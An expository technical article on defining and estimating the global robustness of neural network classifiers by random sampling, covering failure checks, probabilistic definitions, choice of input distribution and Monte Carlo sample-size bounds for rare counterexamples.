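# Estimating and verifying the global robustness of neural networks by sampling, when counterexamples are rare

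## What does it mean for a network to be robust everywhere?

A machine learning model is robust if small changes to an input do not change its answer. Interest in robustness grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers gave different labels to pairs of pictures that people could not tell apart. Most of the research since then concerns local robustness, where a tester takes one input, such as a test image, and examines the inputs close to it. Global robustness concerns all the inputs a network may have to handle.

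No useful network can be globally robust in the literal sense. Researchers therefore work with weaker definitions, most of them probabilistic, and often estimate robustness by drawing random inputs and counting failures. The choice of definition determines what a random sample can establish, and two reasonable definitions can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

### Scores, margins and neighbourhoods

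A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. For example, a toy classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three classes. Class A scores 2x₁ + x₂, class B scores x₁ + 2x₂, and class C always scores 1. At the input (0.6, 0.5), the scores are 1.7, 1.6 and 1.0, so the answer is A.

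The margin measures how close that decision was. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines it by taking a reference class and subtracting its score from the highest score of any other class. With A as the reference, the margin here is 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1. The margin is negative when the reference class has the highest score, and a margin of zero or more is a violation.

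Now suppose that noise or an attacker shifts the input slightly. The original input (0.6, 0.5) is the nominal input, and its neighbourhood of radius r contains all inputs within distance r of it, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, is the largest change to any single number, so with r = 0.1 the neighbourhood is a square with sides of 0.2. The perturbation (−0.08, +0.06) gives the input (0.52, 0.56), where A scores 1.60 and B scores 1.64. The margin is now +0.04, so the answer changes to B. A perturbed input that changes the answer is a counterexample, and a network is locally robust at a nominal input if the neighbourhood contains no counterexamples.

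In this toy case the counterexamples fill one triangular corner of the square, an eighth of its area. A uniformly random perturbation therefore causes a failure with probability 12.5%, which is the local failure probability of this nominal input. With a radius of 0.04 there are no counterexamples. With a radius of exactly 0.05 there is one, at the corner of the square where A and B tie. The network is then not locally robust, although a random perturbation hits that corner with probability zero.

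### Which answers count as failures?

The toy example compared the new answer with the old one. That is only one of three checks that Li and colleagues distinguish. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, had earlier sorted the field's conflicting definitions into the same three groups and named them. Write x for the nominal input, x′ for the perturbed one, f for the network's answer and c for the true label. A perturbed input passes

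- the error-region check if f(x′) = c(x′), so that the answer is correct for the perturbed input itself;
- the corrupted-instance check if f(x′) = c(x), so that the network recovers the true label of the nominal input despite the perturbation;
- the prediction-change check if f(x′) = f(x), so that the network repeats its nominal answer, right or wrong.

The three agree if the network classifies the nominal input correctly and no perturbation within the radius changes the true label. Faint noise on a photograph usually satisfies the second condition. Elsewhere the checks can diverge completely, as a toy problem from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes plain. Inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width r. Every input then has an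 input of the opposite class within distance r. Zhang and colleagues compared a perfect classifier with one that always answers "positive", using the corrupted-instance check. Working out the other two checks for the same problem gives these shares of nominal inputs with a counterexample nearby:

| Check | Perfect classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted instance | 1 | 1/2 |
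| Prediction change | 1 | 0 |

Only the error-region check gives the best score to a classifier that never makes a mistake, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default definition. They also show that the two checks can differ widely on a standard learning problem. They studied rules that take a string of random bits and output "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule involves 4 bits and the learned rule 40. By their theorems, changing the learned rule's prediction takes about 20 bit flips on average, but reaching a string that it gets wrong takes at most 5. The prediction-change check therefore overstates this rule's robustness by a factor of at least four.

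The error-region check is hard to use in practice because it needs a true label for every perturbed input, and testers rarely have one, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. The prediction-change check needs no labels, so it is convenient for sampling, and Li and colleagues use it in their main comparison of methods. But a network that always gives the same wrong answer passes this check. The margin can be used with any of the three checks by changing only the reference class, to c(x′), c(x) or f(x).

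### Why no useful network is robust at every point

If a network passed the prediction-change check in the neighbourhood of radius r around every point of a continuous input space, it would have to give the same answer to every input. Any two inputs can be joined by a straight line divided into steps shorter than r. Each step ends inside the neighbourhood of the point before it, so the answer never changes along the line, and the two inputs must share an answer. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that robustness at every point of a dense space would force constant predictions.

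A network that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, which *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the set of points where an arbitrarily small perturbation can switch the predicted class. In the toy classifier, the boundary between A and B is the line x₁ = x₂. The input (0.5001, 0.5) is so close to this line that it is not robust even at a radius of 0.0001. Better training can move the boundary, but some inputs will always lie next to it.

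The walk in this argument passes through every point on the line, including blends of a cat and a truck that never appear in real photographs. A network can still be robust at every image in a finite set of real ones. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that images in such a set with different predicted labels must lie more than 2r apart. So the obstacle disappears if meaningful inputs of different classes are far enough apart and the boundary runs through the empty space between them. Whether a given network comes close to this ideal depends on where its inputs fall.

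Leino and colleagues also change the network to satisfy a global requirement. They add an "abstain" output and require that two inputs within the chosen distance of each other never receive different answers, unless one of those answers is "abstain". A network that always abstains meets this requirement, so the property is informative only alongside the network's accuracy. Verification research still treats global robustness as a relation between several runs of a network, as in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), whereas local robustness fixes one reference input in advance.

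### Four weaker definitions

Most work on sampling does not modify the classifier and tolerates some failures. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that training is itself a random process and that a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on its entire input space. If it fails only on very improbable inputs, it may be reasonable to call it robust. A single counterexample then does not disprove robustness, because the claim being tested is about how probable failures are. This reasoning suits noise and wear better than it suits an attacker, who can seek out the improbable inputs.

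To make "improbable" precise, let D be the input distribution, the probability distribution from which nominal inputs come. Let B(x, r) be the neighbourhood of radius r around x, and let p(x) be the local failure probability at x. The strictest of the four definitions measures how often a nominal input has any counterexample nearby:

$$R_{\text{any}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{some } x' \in B(x,r) \text{ is a counterexample}\big]$$

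Under the corrupted-instance check, Zhang and colleagues showed, this risk splits exactly into two parts. Either the network misclassifies the nominal input, which then counts as its own counterexample, or the network classifies it correctly but a decision boundary passes within distance r:

$$R_{\text{any}} = \text{classification risk} + \text{boundary risk}$$

A network that misclassifies 5% of inputs and has a boundary too close to another 12% has a risk of 17%. Moving the boundary away from the data can remove the 12%, but the 5% remains until accuracy improves. If the check only tests whether the prediction changes within an input's neighbourhood, 17% is an upper limit, because a misclassified input far from the boundary keeps the same wrong answer throughout its neighbourhood and doesn't count as a violation.

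For the error-region check, Li and colleagues add a third term, the ground-truth boundary risk. It covers correctly classified inputs that lie near a true class boundary but not near the network's own. Close to such an input, the true label changes but the network's answer does not. They approximate the risk by the sum of the three terms, which is exact if the zones around the two kinds of boundary do not overlap. This condition is hard for a good classifier to meet, because its boundary follows the true one. For the perfect classifier on the striped interval, the three terms add up to 1, although the actual risk is 0. The approximation is safer when the input distribution stays well away from the true class boundaries, which is the setting Li and colleagues have in mind.

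The next definition ignores counterexamples that are rare enough within their neighbourhood. Li and colleagues set a local threshold t and count a nominal input as robust if its local failure probability is at most t:

$$R_t = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[p(x) > t\big]$$

The cumulative robustness curve plots 1 − R_t, the share of inputs that count as robust, against t. Robey, Chamon and colleagues had used the same quantity as a training goal in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). They argued that the worst-case view gives every perturbation equal weight and so overcompensates for rare events.

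Li and colleagues write that their definition reduces to R_any when t = 0. The two differ slightly, as the mathematics of Robey and colleagues shows, because a threshold of zero still allows sets of counterexamples with probability zero, such as the single corner in the toy example at radius 0.05. If a network's scores vary continuously, the two definitions agree as soon as some margin in the neighbourhood is strictly positive, since a small patch around that point must then fail as well. The patch can still be far too small for random sampling to hit.

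Wang and colleagues do without a threshold and take the average failure probability over inputs and perturbations:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[p(x)\big]$$

If the reference is the true label of the nominal input, this is the network's error rate on noisy inputs. Wang and colleagues present it as a complement to worst-case measures, for cases where perturbations arise by chance.

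The last definition exempts inputs on which the network is unsure. Prediction confidence is the score that a network gives its own answer, usually after a softmax function has turned the class scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, who also built an automated verifier that proves the property with the help of an approximated softmax, require robustness only where confidence exceeds a level κ. Blohm and colleagues relax this further and allow a small probability ε of exceptions:

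$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\text{a counterexample lies closer than } r \;\big|\; \text{confidence}(x) \ge \kappa\big] < \varepsilon$$

On a decision boundary, at least two classes tie for the highest score, so softmax confidence there cannot exceed one half. Any confidence threshold κ above one half therefore exempts points on the boundary. A network still fails the test if its confidence rises too steeply on either side of the boundary.

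But confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. The toy classifier has a confidence of 42% at (0.6, 0.5), so a requirement with κ = 0.9 would exempt that input. Multiplying all its scores by 100 leaves every answer and every counterexample the same, but it raises the confidence above 99.99%, so the input becomes a violation at r = 0.1. A comparison of two networks at the same κ can therefore reflect the scale of their scores as much as their robustness.

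### When the average and the threshold disagree

Two imaginary networks, G and H, each fail only when certain nominal inputs are perturbed. G is fragile on 2% of nominal inputs, where half of all perturbations cause a failure. H has a mild weakness on 10% of nominal inputs, where one perturbation in a hundred causes a failure.

| Measure | Network G | Network H |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability | 1% | 0.1% |
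| Share of inputs above t = 0.001 | 2% | 10% |
| Share of inputs above t = 0.05 | 2% | 0% |

H is ten times better than G when judged by the average. G is five times better when judged by the share above a threshold of 0.001, but H is better again at a threshold of 0.05. If the perturbations are sensor noise, H is the better choice because it will fail less often in use. G is safer against an attacker who can search a whole neighbourhood, because 98% of its inputs have no counterexamples in their neighbourhoods.

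Wang and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in medical imaging. One network withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise often fools it on the other 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, but is fully robust on far fewer scans. Wang and colleagues prefer the second network for patients whose scans come from imperfect machines.

In their experiments, the network that was more accurate under random noise was less accurate under attack. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one using randomly perturbed images and the other using images that an attack algorithm had altered to mislead it. With random noise at test time, the noise-trained network classified 92.4% of images correctly and the attack-trained one 88.1%. Under attack within the same radius, the figures were 0.2% and 40.1%. The attack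 took only seven steps per image, so the true shares of images without any counterexample may be lower still. For the noise-trained network, almost every image had a counterexample nearby, but random noise seldom produced one.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to thresholds altogether. They argue that a threshold is an extra parameter that needs its own justification, and that a lenient choice inflates the robustness score. They instead measure average correctness across random neighbourhoods, which they call tower robustness and bound from samples. Their objection is fair when robustness is reported at a single threshold, since the table above shows that the choice of t can change which network scores best. A curve over many values of t avoids this problem and keeps information that the average loses. An average failure rate of 1% may mean that every input fails once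 in a hundred perturbations, or that one input in a hundred fails every time. Very rare failures also barely change the average. If 2% of inputs fail half the time, the average failure rate is about 1% whether the other 98% have a local failure probability of one in a million or one in a quadrillion.

### Two layers of chance

All of these definitions involve a random choice of nominal input, and the threshold and the average also involve a random perturbation around it. Two-level sampling estimates them directly by drawing N nominal inputs from D, drawing M perturbations in the neighbourhood of each, and running the network on all N × M perturbed inputs. The result depends on both D and the distribution of perturbations. Perturbations are commonly drawn uniformly from the neighbourhood, and Wang and colleagues advise that any distribution used should cover every kind of perturbation of concern.

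The two layers of sampling can be treated as one when estimating the average, R_avg, because a random input with a random perturbation is a random noisy input. The share of failures among such inputs is an unbiased estimate of R_avg even with one perturbation per input (M = 1). Wang and colleagues found that this was often accurate enough in practice. They explain that a small group of fragile inputs usually dominates the average, so large relative errors on the robust majority matter little, and that errors tend to cancel across a large dataset.

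The share above a threshold does not allow this shortcut, because the tester must decide whether p(x) exceeds t for each nominal input before counting inputs. Suppose that t is one in a million and that every nominal input has a local failure probability of one in 100,000, ten times t. The true share above the threshold is then 100%. With M = 1,000 perturbations per input, however, about 99% of the inputs show no failure and pass as robust, so the estimate comes out near 1%. Drawing more nominal inputs only makes the tester more confident in the wrong figure. The error comes from testing too few perturbations per input, and the straightforward remedy is to raise M to the millions for every input. According to Li and colleagues, the main obstacle to the direct method is that a violation with a probability above zero may never turn up with any reasonable M.

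R_any is harder still, because no finite number of harmless perturbations proves that a neighbourhood contains no counterexample. Blohm and colleagues avoid inner sampling in their confidence-based version. They draw nominal inputs at random and pass each one to a robustness oracle, which is any procedure that returns the distance from the input to its nearest counterexample. An exact verifier can serve as the oracle, but it requires a lot of computation. An attack algorithm is much faster, but it gives only an upper bound on that distance because it may miss a closer counterexample.

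## Which inputs should be sampled?

The result of any sampling test depends on the input distribution D. In the toy classifier, suppose both numbers lie between 1 and 2, where class C never wins. If D is uniform over this square, x₁ and x₂ differ by no more than 0.2 in 36% of nominal inputs, so 36% have a counterexample within a radius of 0.1. For the same network, the figure is zero if D only produces inputs whose two numbers differ by more than 0.2.

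Testers usually want D to match the inputs that the network will meet in use. An early definition of probabilistic robustness, in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), refers to pairs of inputs "drawn from the real-world". Nobody has a formula for that distribution, so a tester has to sample from a substitute. Li and colleagues set three requirements for it:

- it should contain the inputs that people find meaningful, and concentrate on them;
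- it should overlap as little as possible with the true boundaries between classes;
- the tester should be able to draw large numbers of samples quickly.

### Random pixels, test images and noisy test images

The simplest choice is a uniform distribution over the whole input space. For a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, each pixel then gets an independent random brightness between 0 and 1. The average brightness of the 784 pixels is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so practically every draw looks like grey static rather than a handwritten digit, which is mostly background. Li and colleagues reject this choice because the counterexamples it yields may be meaningless to a person. They also reject sampling from the whole region that the network assigns to a class, because that region can cross the true class boundary.

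Held-out data, real examples that the network did not see in training, are meaningful but scarce. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images. If a network is fragile on one digit in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the test set contains no such digit. Even the ranking of networks depends on which images the tester picks. *GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) ranked classifiers for ImageNet, a large photo collection, by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Across 100 random selections of 10,000 images, the rank correlation with the ranking from all 50,000 images averaged 0.907, where 1 would mean the same order.

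Adding random noise to held-out images gives an unlimited supply of samples. Blohm and colleagues did this to obtain the 989,534 images that some of their certificates required. But these samples cluster around the original images, so they contain no new handwriting or objects. Blohm and colleagues also checked their certificates against separate, real test images in 230 trials on 40 networks. In 19 trials, the test images broke the certified limits more often than the guarantee allowed. Each certificate had a nominal 1% chance of being wrong, so about two failures would be expected. Chance variation among the test images may explain some of the excess. But five of the six failures for one small type of MNIST network came from a single split of the data, and Blohm and colleagues suspect that the noisy images from this split did not match the real distribution.

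### Images from a generative model

A generative model turns random numbers into new examples that resemble its training data. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed using such models to specify global robustness. They trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. For each digit c, a generator G_c takes a vector z of normally distributed random numbers and outputs an image of c. The classifier f then labels the image, and c serves as the correct answer. With a radius s and a tolerated probability ε, the classifier is globally robust if, for every digit c,

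$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[f(G_c(z')) = c \text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \|z'-z\| \le s\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

This resembles the strict definition R_any, except that the neighbourhood surrounds the random vector z instead of the image. A small change to z tends to reshape the digit slightly, whereas a small change to the pixels would add speckle. When Fijalkow and Gupta took a random walk through values of z, the generator produced a series of gradually changing 8s.

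They did not estimate this probability, because checking a single neighbourhood took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, the 10,000 checks needed for a precision of about one percentage point would take a week. Instead, they searched for nearby pairs of random vectors whose images received different answers. They found such pairs in under a minute, even for a network trained to resist attacks. They also measured the accuracy of eight classifiers on unperturbed generated digits, using one set of GANs trained on standard MNIST digits and another trained on a larger set that included rotated, sheared and shifted copies. Four of the eight show the pattern:

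| Classifier | Accuracy on test set | On digits from standard GANs | On digits from GANs trained with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 99.79% | 98.89% | 92.82% |
| Small, trained with altered copies | 99.90% | 97.84% | 95.20% |
| Large, trained with altered copies | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |
| Defensive distillation (a robust training method) | 99.17% | 99.64% | 94.78% |

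The most accurate classifier on the test set was the least accurate on digits from the standard GANs, and vice versa. To see how much the results depended on the generator, Fijalkow and Gupta trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got similar results from both. This rules out some accidents of training, but the two GANs could still share the same gaps because they learned from the same kind of data by the same procedure. The last column of the table shows that a change in the training data can lower a classifier's accuracy by six percentage points.

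Some of the generated images are also poor. Five people correctly identified 96 of 100 generated digits, and the other four were "rubbish" or misread. If a few per cent of the images have no valid label, a tester cannot detect a failure rate of one in a million among them.

Li, Chen and Ho use generated images for a faster estimate that needs neither a search nor a proof for each image. Their GREAT Score is meant to estimate the average distance from a nominal input to its nearest counterexample, in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance). The classifier's outputs must first lie between 0 and 1, for example after a softmax. For a generated image x of class c, with f_k(x) as the output for class k, the local score is

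$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\cdot\max\Big\{f_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} f_k(x),\; 0\Big\}$$

GREAT Score is the average of a quantity g over generated images, 500 of them in the main experiments. For each image, g is the network's lead for the correct class multiplied by about 1.25, or zero if the network is wrong. Li, Chen and Ho's theorem on sample size only guarantees with 95% confidence that such an average is within 0.80 of its true value, which is too loose to be useful when the scores range from 0.11 to 0.58. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives a tighter bound of ±0.08.

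They tested the score on 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The score's rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66, and computing it was roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than running AutoAttack. Calibration raised the correlation to 0.90, but it requires running another attack on the generated images. It adjusts the function that produces the outputs until the ranking best matches that attack's results. The form of that function matters a great deal, since a softmax alone, tuned in the same way, gave a correlation of −0.50.

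Li, Chen and Ho also present the score as a certified lower bound on the average distance. The toy classifier shows that this cannot hold in general. If all its scores are multiplied by 100, its lead after the softmax at (0.6, 0.5) is almost 1, so g is about 1.25, but the nearest counterexample is only 0.07 away. For a generator that always produced this input, the "lower bound" would be almost 18 times too high. The proof limits how fast an average over random noise can change, and that limit does not apply to single images. On the 17 networks, the average scores did stay below the average distances that an attack found, but these networks come from a ranking of models trained for robustness. GREAT Score is better used as a quick way to rank similar networks than as a guarantee.

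### Handwriting from a probabilistic program

Li and colleagues argue that a probabilistic program, which is a procedure with random choices, can meet all three of their requirements. An expert designs the procedure, and a learning algorithm fits the probabilities to examples. Li and colleagues use Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum developed for Omniglot in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems.

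BPL works on two levels, which *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey, describes as one program for new characters and another for new examples of a given character. On the upper level, BPL makes a recipe for a character:

1. It draws the number of pen strokes, and the number of movements in each stroke, from the frequencies in 30 alphabets.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of basic pen movements. The probability of each movement depends on the one before.
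3. It draws a size and a set of control points for each movement, which define a smooth curve.
4. It chooses where each stroke begins: at the start, at the end or along the length of an earlier stroke, or independently.

The class label stands for a finished recipe, which BPL can also infer from a single image of the character. To produce a new image of that class, BPL keeps the recipe and continues on the lower level:

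5. It adds small random errors to the control points and sizes, to imitate an unsteady hand.
6. It picks the exact starting point of each stroke, in line with the recipe.
7. It warps the whole character, for example by stretching it.
8. It spreads ink along the strokes, which gives each pixel a probability of being inked, and then draws each pixel at random.

A tester repeats steps 5 to 8 for every nominal input and knows each image's intended label without asking anyone. Li and colleagues took the nominal inputs for their Omniglot experiments from BPL.

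Lake and colleagues showed people nine human drawings of a character next to nine by BPL, and the judges identified BPL's only 52% of the time. But BPL does not represent symmetry, parallel lines or optional parts, such as the crossbar that some people put through a 7. If it learned to draw a 7 from an image without a crossbar, it would not add one. Designing a program like BPL also requires knowing how the inputs arise. This is feasible for pen strokes, and Lake and colleagues suggest gestures and spoken words as further candidates. A program that covers photographs of street scenes would be much harder to write.

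### What if the sampler misses the failures?

Suppose 1 in 1,000 real digits is a crossed 7, the network misreads every crossed 7, and the sampler never produces one. The test may then find no failures, although the real failure rate is at least 0.1%.

Blohm and colleagues give a correction for such gaps. It uses the total variation distance Λ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the example, Λ is at least 0.001, because crossed 7s have a probability of 0.001 in reality and zero in the sampler. Their original guarantee, which a later section explains, applies when a large enough sample contains no violations. It then limits the failure rate among confident inputs to ε/p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs that reach the required confidence. If the sample comes from a substitute distribution, the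 real probability of a confident failure may be higher by up to Λ, and the real share of confident inputs may be lower by up to Λ. The limit therefore becomes

$$\frac{\varepsilon+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}$$

With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, which Blohm and colleagues used in many of their experiments, even a small Λ has a large effect:

| Λ | Limit on the failure rate among confident inputs |
|---|---|
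| 0 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 12% |
| 0.005 | over 100%, so no information |

More samples cannot repair this. If Λ is 0.001, the limit stays above 11% even as ε shrinks towards zero.

The correction is useful only if the tester knows Λ, which is very hard to determine for images. One approach is to train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier is right with probability (1 + Λ)/2. If Λ were 0.001, no classifier could be right more than 50.05% of the time. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* that even a four-layer network was right almost 100% of the time for every generator they tried, which puts Λ close to 1. Λ is also close to 1 for test images with added noise, because a real MNIST digit has hundreds of perfectly black background pixels and random noise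 brightens about half of them. The 52% result for BPL does not show that its Λ is low, since a network may detect differences that people miss.

Some of these differences may be faint traces that have no effect on robustness, in which case Λ is too pessimistic. But Li, Chen and Ho found a difference in robustness itself, as all 17 of their networks withstood AutoAttack on a larger share of generated images than of real test images, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Since Λ is at least as large as the difference for any single event, it must be roughly 0.1 or more here, about ten times the value of p_min in the example. The generated images were easier, perhaps because the GAN had learned to imitate training images that the networks were also trained on.

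Sehwag and colleagues propose the conditional Wasserstein distance, which gives little weight to slight differences between generated and real images. It is the average distance one would have to move the images of each class to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a nominal input changes its distance to the nearest counterexample by at most the distance moved, so the average distance to a counterexample cannot differ between the two distributions by more than the Wasserstein distance. But this average hardly changes if one input in 10,000 loses all its robustness, so it is a poor guide to rare failures. The Wasserstein distance is also hard to compute from samples. Sehwag and colleagues instead use a lower bound on it, which can show that a generator is far from the real data but not that it is close.

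It may be more practical to compare the two distributions only on the network's confidence and the distance to the nearest counterexample, because the proof by Blohm and colleagues uses no other facts about each input. A tester can make this comparison with real test images, but with 10,000 of them the uncertainty is about one percentage point, which is as large as p_min in the example. Reducing it to a tenth of a point takes about a million real images. The certificate requires roughly that many samples, so a tester who had them could use them directly instead of a generator.

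## How much can plain random sampling establish?

The simplest way to estimate robustness for a given input distribution is plain Monte Carlo. The tester draws n independent samples from the distribution, runs the network on each and counts the failures. If k samples fail, the estimate of the failure probability p is k/n. Depending on what the tester samples, p may be the local failure probability of one nominal input or the average, R_avg, over many nominal inputs.

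The method treats the network as a black box. Beck and Zuev (2015) stress in *Rare Event Simulation* that its accuracy does not depend on the number of dimensions or on the shape of the failure region. The number of samples needed depends on how small p is, so for the same p, a classifier of million-pixel images needs no more samples than the toy classifier with its two input numbers.

### From a count to a guarantee

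Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is far from the truth:

$$\Pr\big[\,|k/n - p| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). An error of at most 0.01 with δ = 0.01 requires about 26,500 samples, and making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many.

Testers can also combine several guarantees of this kind. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that uses both a learned classifier and sampling, either of which can introduce errors. Its worked example allows a total error of 5 percentage points: one for the classifier's error rate on held-out data, two for the uncertainty in that rate, and two for the sampling error. With δ = 0.0005 for the sampling part, Hoeffding's inequality requires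 about 10,400 samples.

The inequality holds for every p, so it has to allow for the worst case, p = 1/2, where counts vary most. When p is close to zero, a tester who only needs an upper limit can do much better. Suppose that p is greater than ε. Each sample then avoids failure with a probability below 1 − ε, and all n samples avoid it with a probability of at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

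Suppose a network fails on a randomly drawn input with probability p. If p is at least ε, the probability that n independent samples all pass is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is no more than δ when n is at least ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, a tester needs about 46,000 samples without a single failure. Even then, p need not be zero. *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* (Downing and Bultan, 2023) also stresses this limitation of sampling.

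The zero-failure rule is also hard on good networks. If p is 0.00005, half the permitted limit, the chance of 46,000 clean samples is only 10%. An exact binomial test is more forgiving because it allows some failures. After k failures in n samples, the upper limit on p is the value p_U that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

Any p above p_U would produce k or fewer failures with a probability below δ. With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule again. The approximate sample sizes for δ = 0.01 are:

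| ε | Clean run shows p ≤ ε | Run with one failure shows p ≤ ε | Hoeffding, error at most ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 660 | 26,500 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 6,600 | 2.65 million |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 66,000 | 265 million |

These guarantees require the tester to fix the sample size and the pass mark in advance. If p is exactly 0.0001, a run of 46,000 samples has a 1% chance of being clean. A tester who discards each failed run and tries again, for up to 100 runs in total, has a 63% chance of getting a clean one. Checking the result after every sample and stopping at a favourable moment causes a similar problem. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. The tester can stop at any time, but the intervals are wider, so the same precision takes more samples.

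δ is how often the method errs, not the probability that this network exceeds the limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each value of p was before the test. Beck and Zuev's Bayesian version treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the probability that p exceeds 0.0001 after 46,000 samples without a counterexample is also about 1%.

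### The cost of a relative error

An absolute error of 0.0001 is of little use if p is one in a billion, because an estimate of zero already achieves it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) therefore measures the error relative to p. The count k has a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). Dividing this by np gives the relative standard deviation of the estimate:

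$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, np must be 100, so the tester needs about 100/p samples. Since np is the expected number of failures, this means sampling until about 100 failures appear. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) gives engineers the same rule, that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ takes about 10ʳ⁺² simulations.

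The 10% here is one standard deviation, so roughly one estimate in three will be off by more than 10%. Keeping 99% of estimates within 10% of the truth requires a sample large enough to expect about 660 failures, instead of 100.

Researchers often use plain Monte Carlo to check faster methods, but the number of samples limits how rare a failure they can check. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes an estimator for rare failures, uses the failure rate over a million random perturbations of each MNIST image as its ground truth. This rate is accurate to within about 10% when the local failure probability is 0.0001 or more. If an image's local failure probability is one in ten million, there is a 90% chance that none of the million perturbations causes a failure.

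### A failure probability of one in a billion

Consider a neighbourhood in which the margin of a random perturbation follows a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 1. A violation therefore lies at least six standard deviations above the mean, and its probability is

$$p = 1-\Phi(6) \approx 9.9\times 10^{-10}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Plain Monte Carlo then gives the following results:

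| Samples | Expected failures | Chance of no failures | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 99.9% | over 3,000% |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 37% | 101% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10¹¹ | 99 | practically zero | 10% |

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.003 seconds per sample for large photo classifiers. At that speed, 10¹¹ samples from one neighbourhood would take almost ten years.

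Establishing an upper limit on the failure probability takes fewer samples than estimating it, but still too many to be practical. Ray and Thakkar calculate that showing a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ with δ = 0.05 takes about three billion runs without a failure. The failure probability of the neighbourhood in the example is only just within this limit, so there is only a 5% chance that three billion samples would contain no failures.

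Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of samples needed for ordinary software by proving parts of the input space safe and sampling only the rest. If the unproven part has a probability of one in a thousand, three million samples from it without a violation are enough. Mangal and colleagues had suggested a similar combination for neural networks, because plain sampling can require too many samples when violations are unlikely. But this combination requires a proof that almost the entire input space is safe.

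A tester could estimate the mean and standard deviation of the margins from a thousand samples and use them to calculate p, but only because the example assumes a normal distribution. Even then, a standard deviation that is 5% too high makes the estimate more than five times too large. In a real network, a small region of counterexamples with a probability of one in a million would make the true p a thousand times higher, and a thousand samples would almost certainly miss it. Multilevel splitting also uses the margins, which contain information that a count of failures leaves out, but it doesn't assume a particular distribution.

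### Why an average is easier than a threshold

Very rare failures hardly affect the average failure probability over all inputs, because the fragile inputs dominate it. Suppose that 1% of nominal inputs fail under 10% of perturbations and that the other 99% have a local failure probability of one in a billion. The average is then 0.001, and plain random sampling can estimate it with a relative error of 10% using about 100,000 network calls. Estimating the local failure probability of one robust input to the same accuracy would take 10¹¹ calls.

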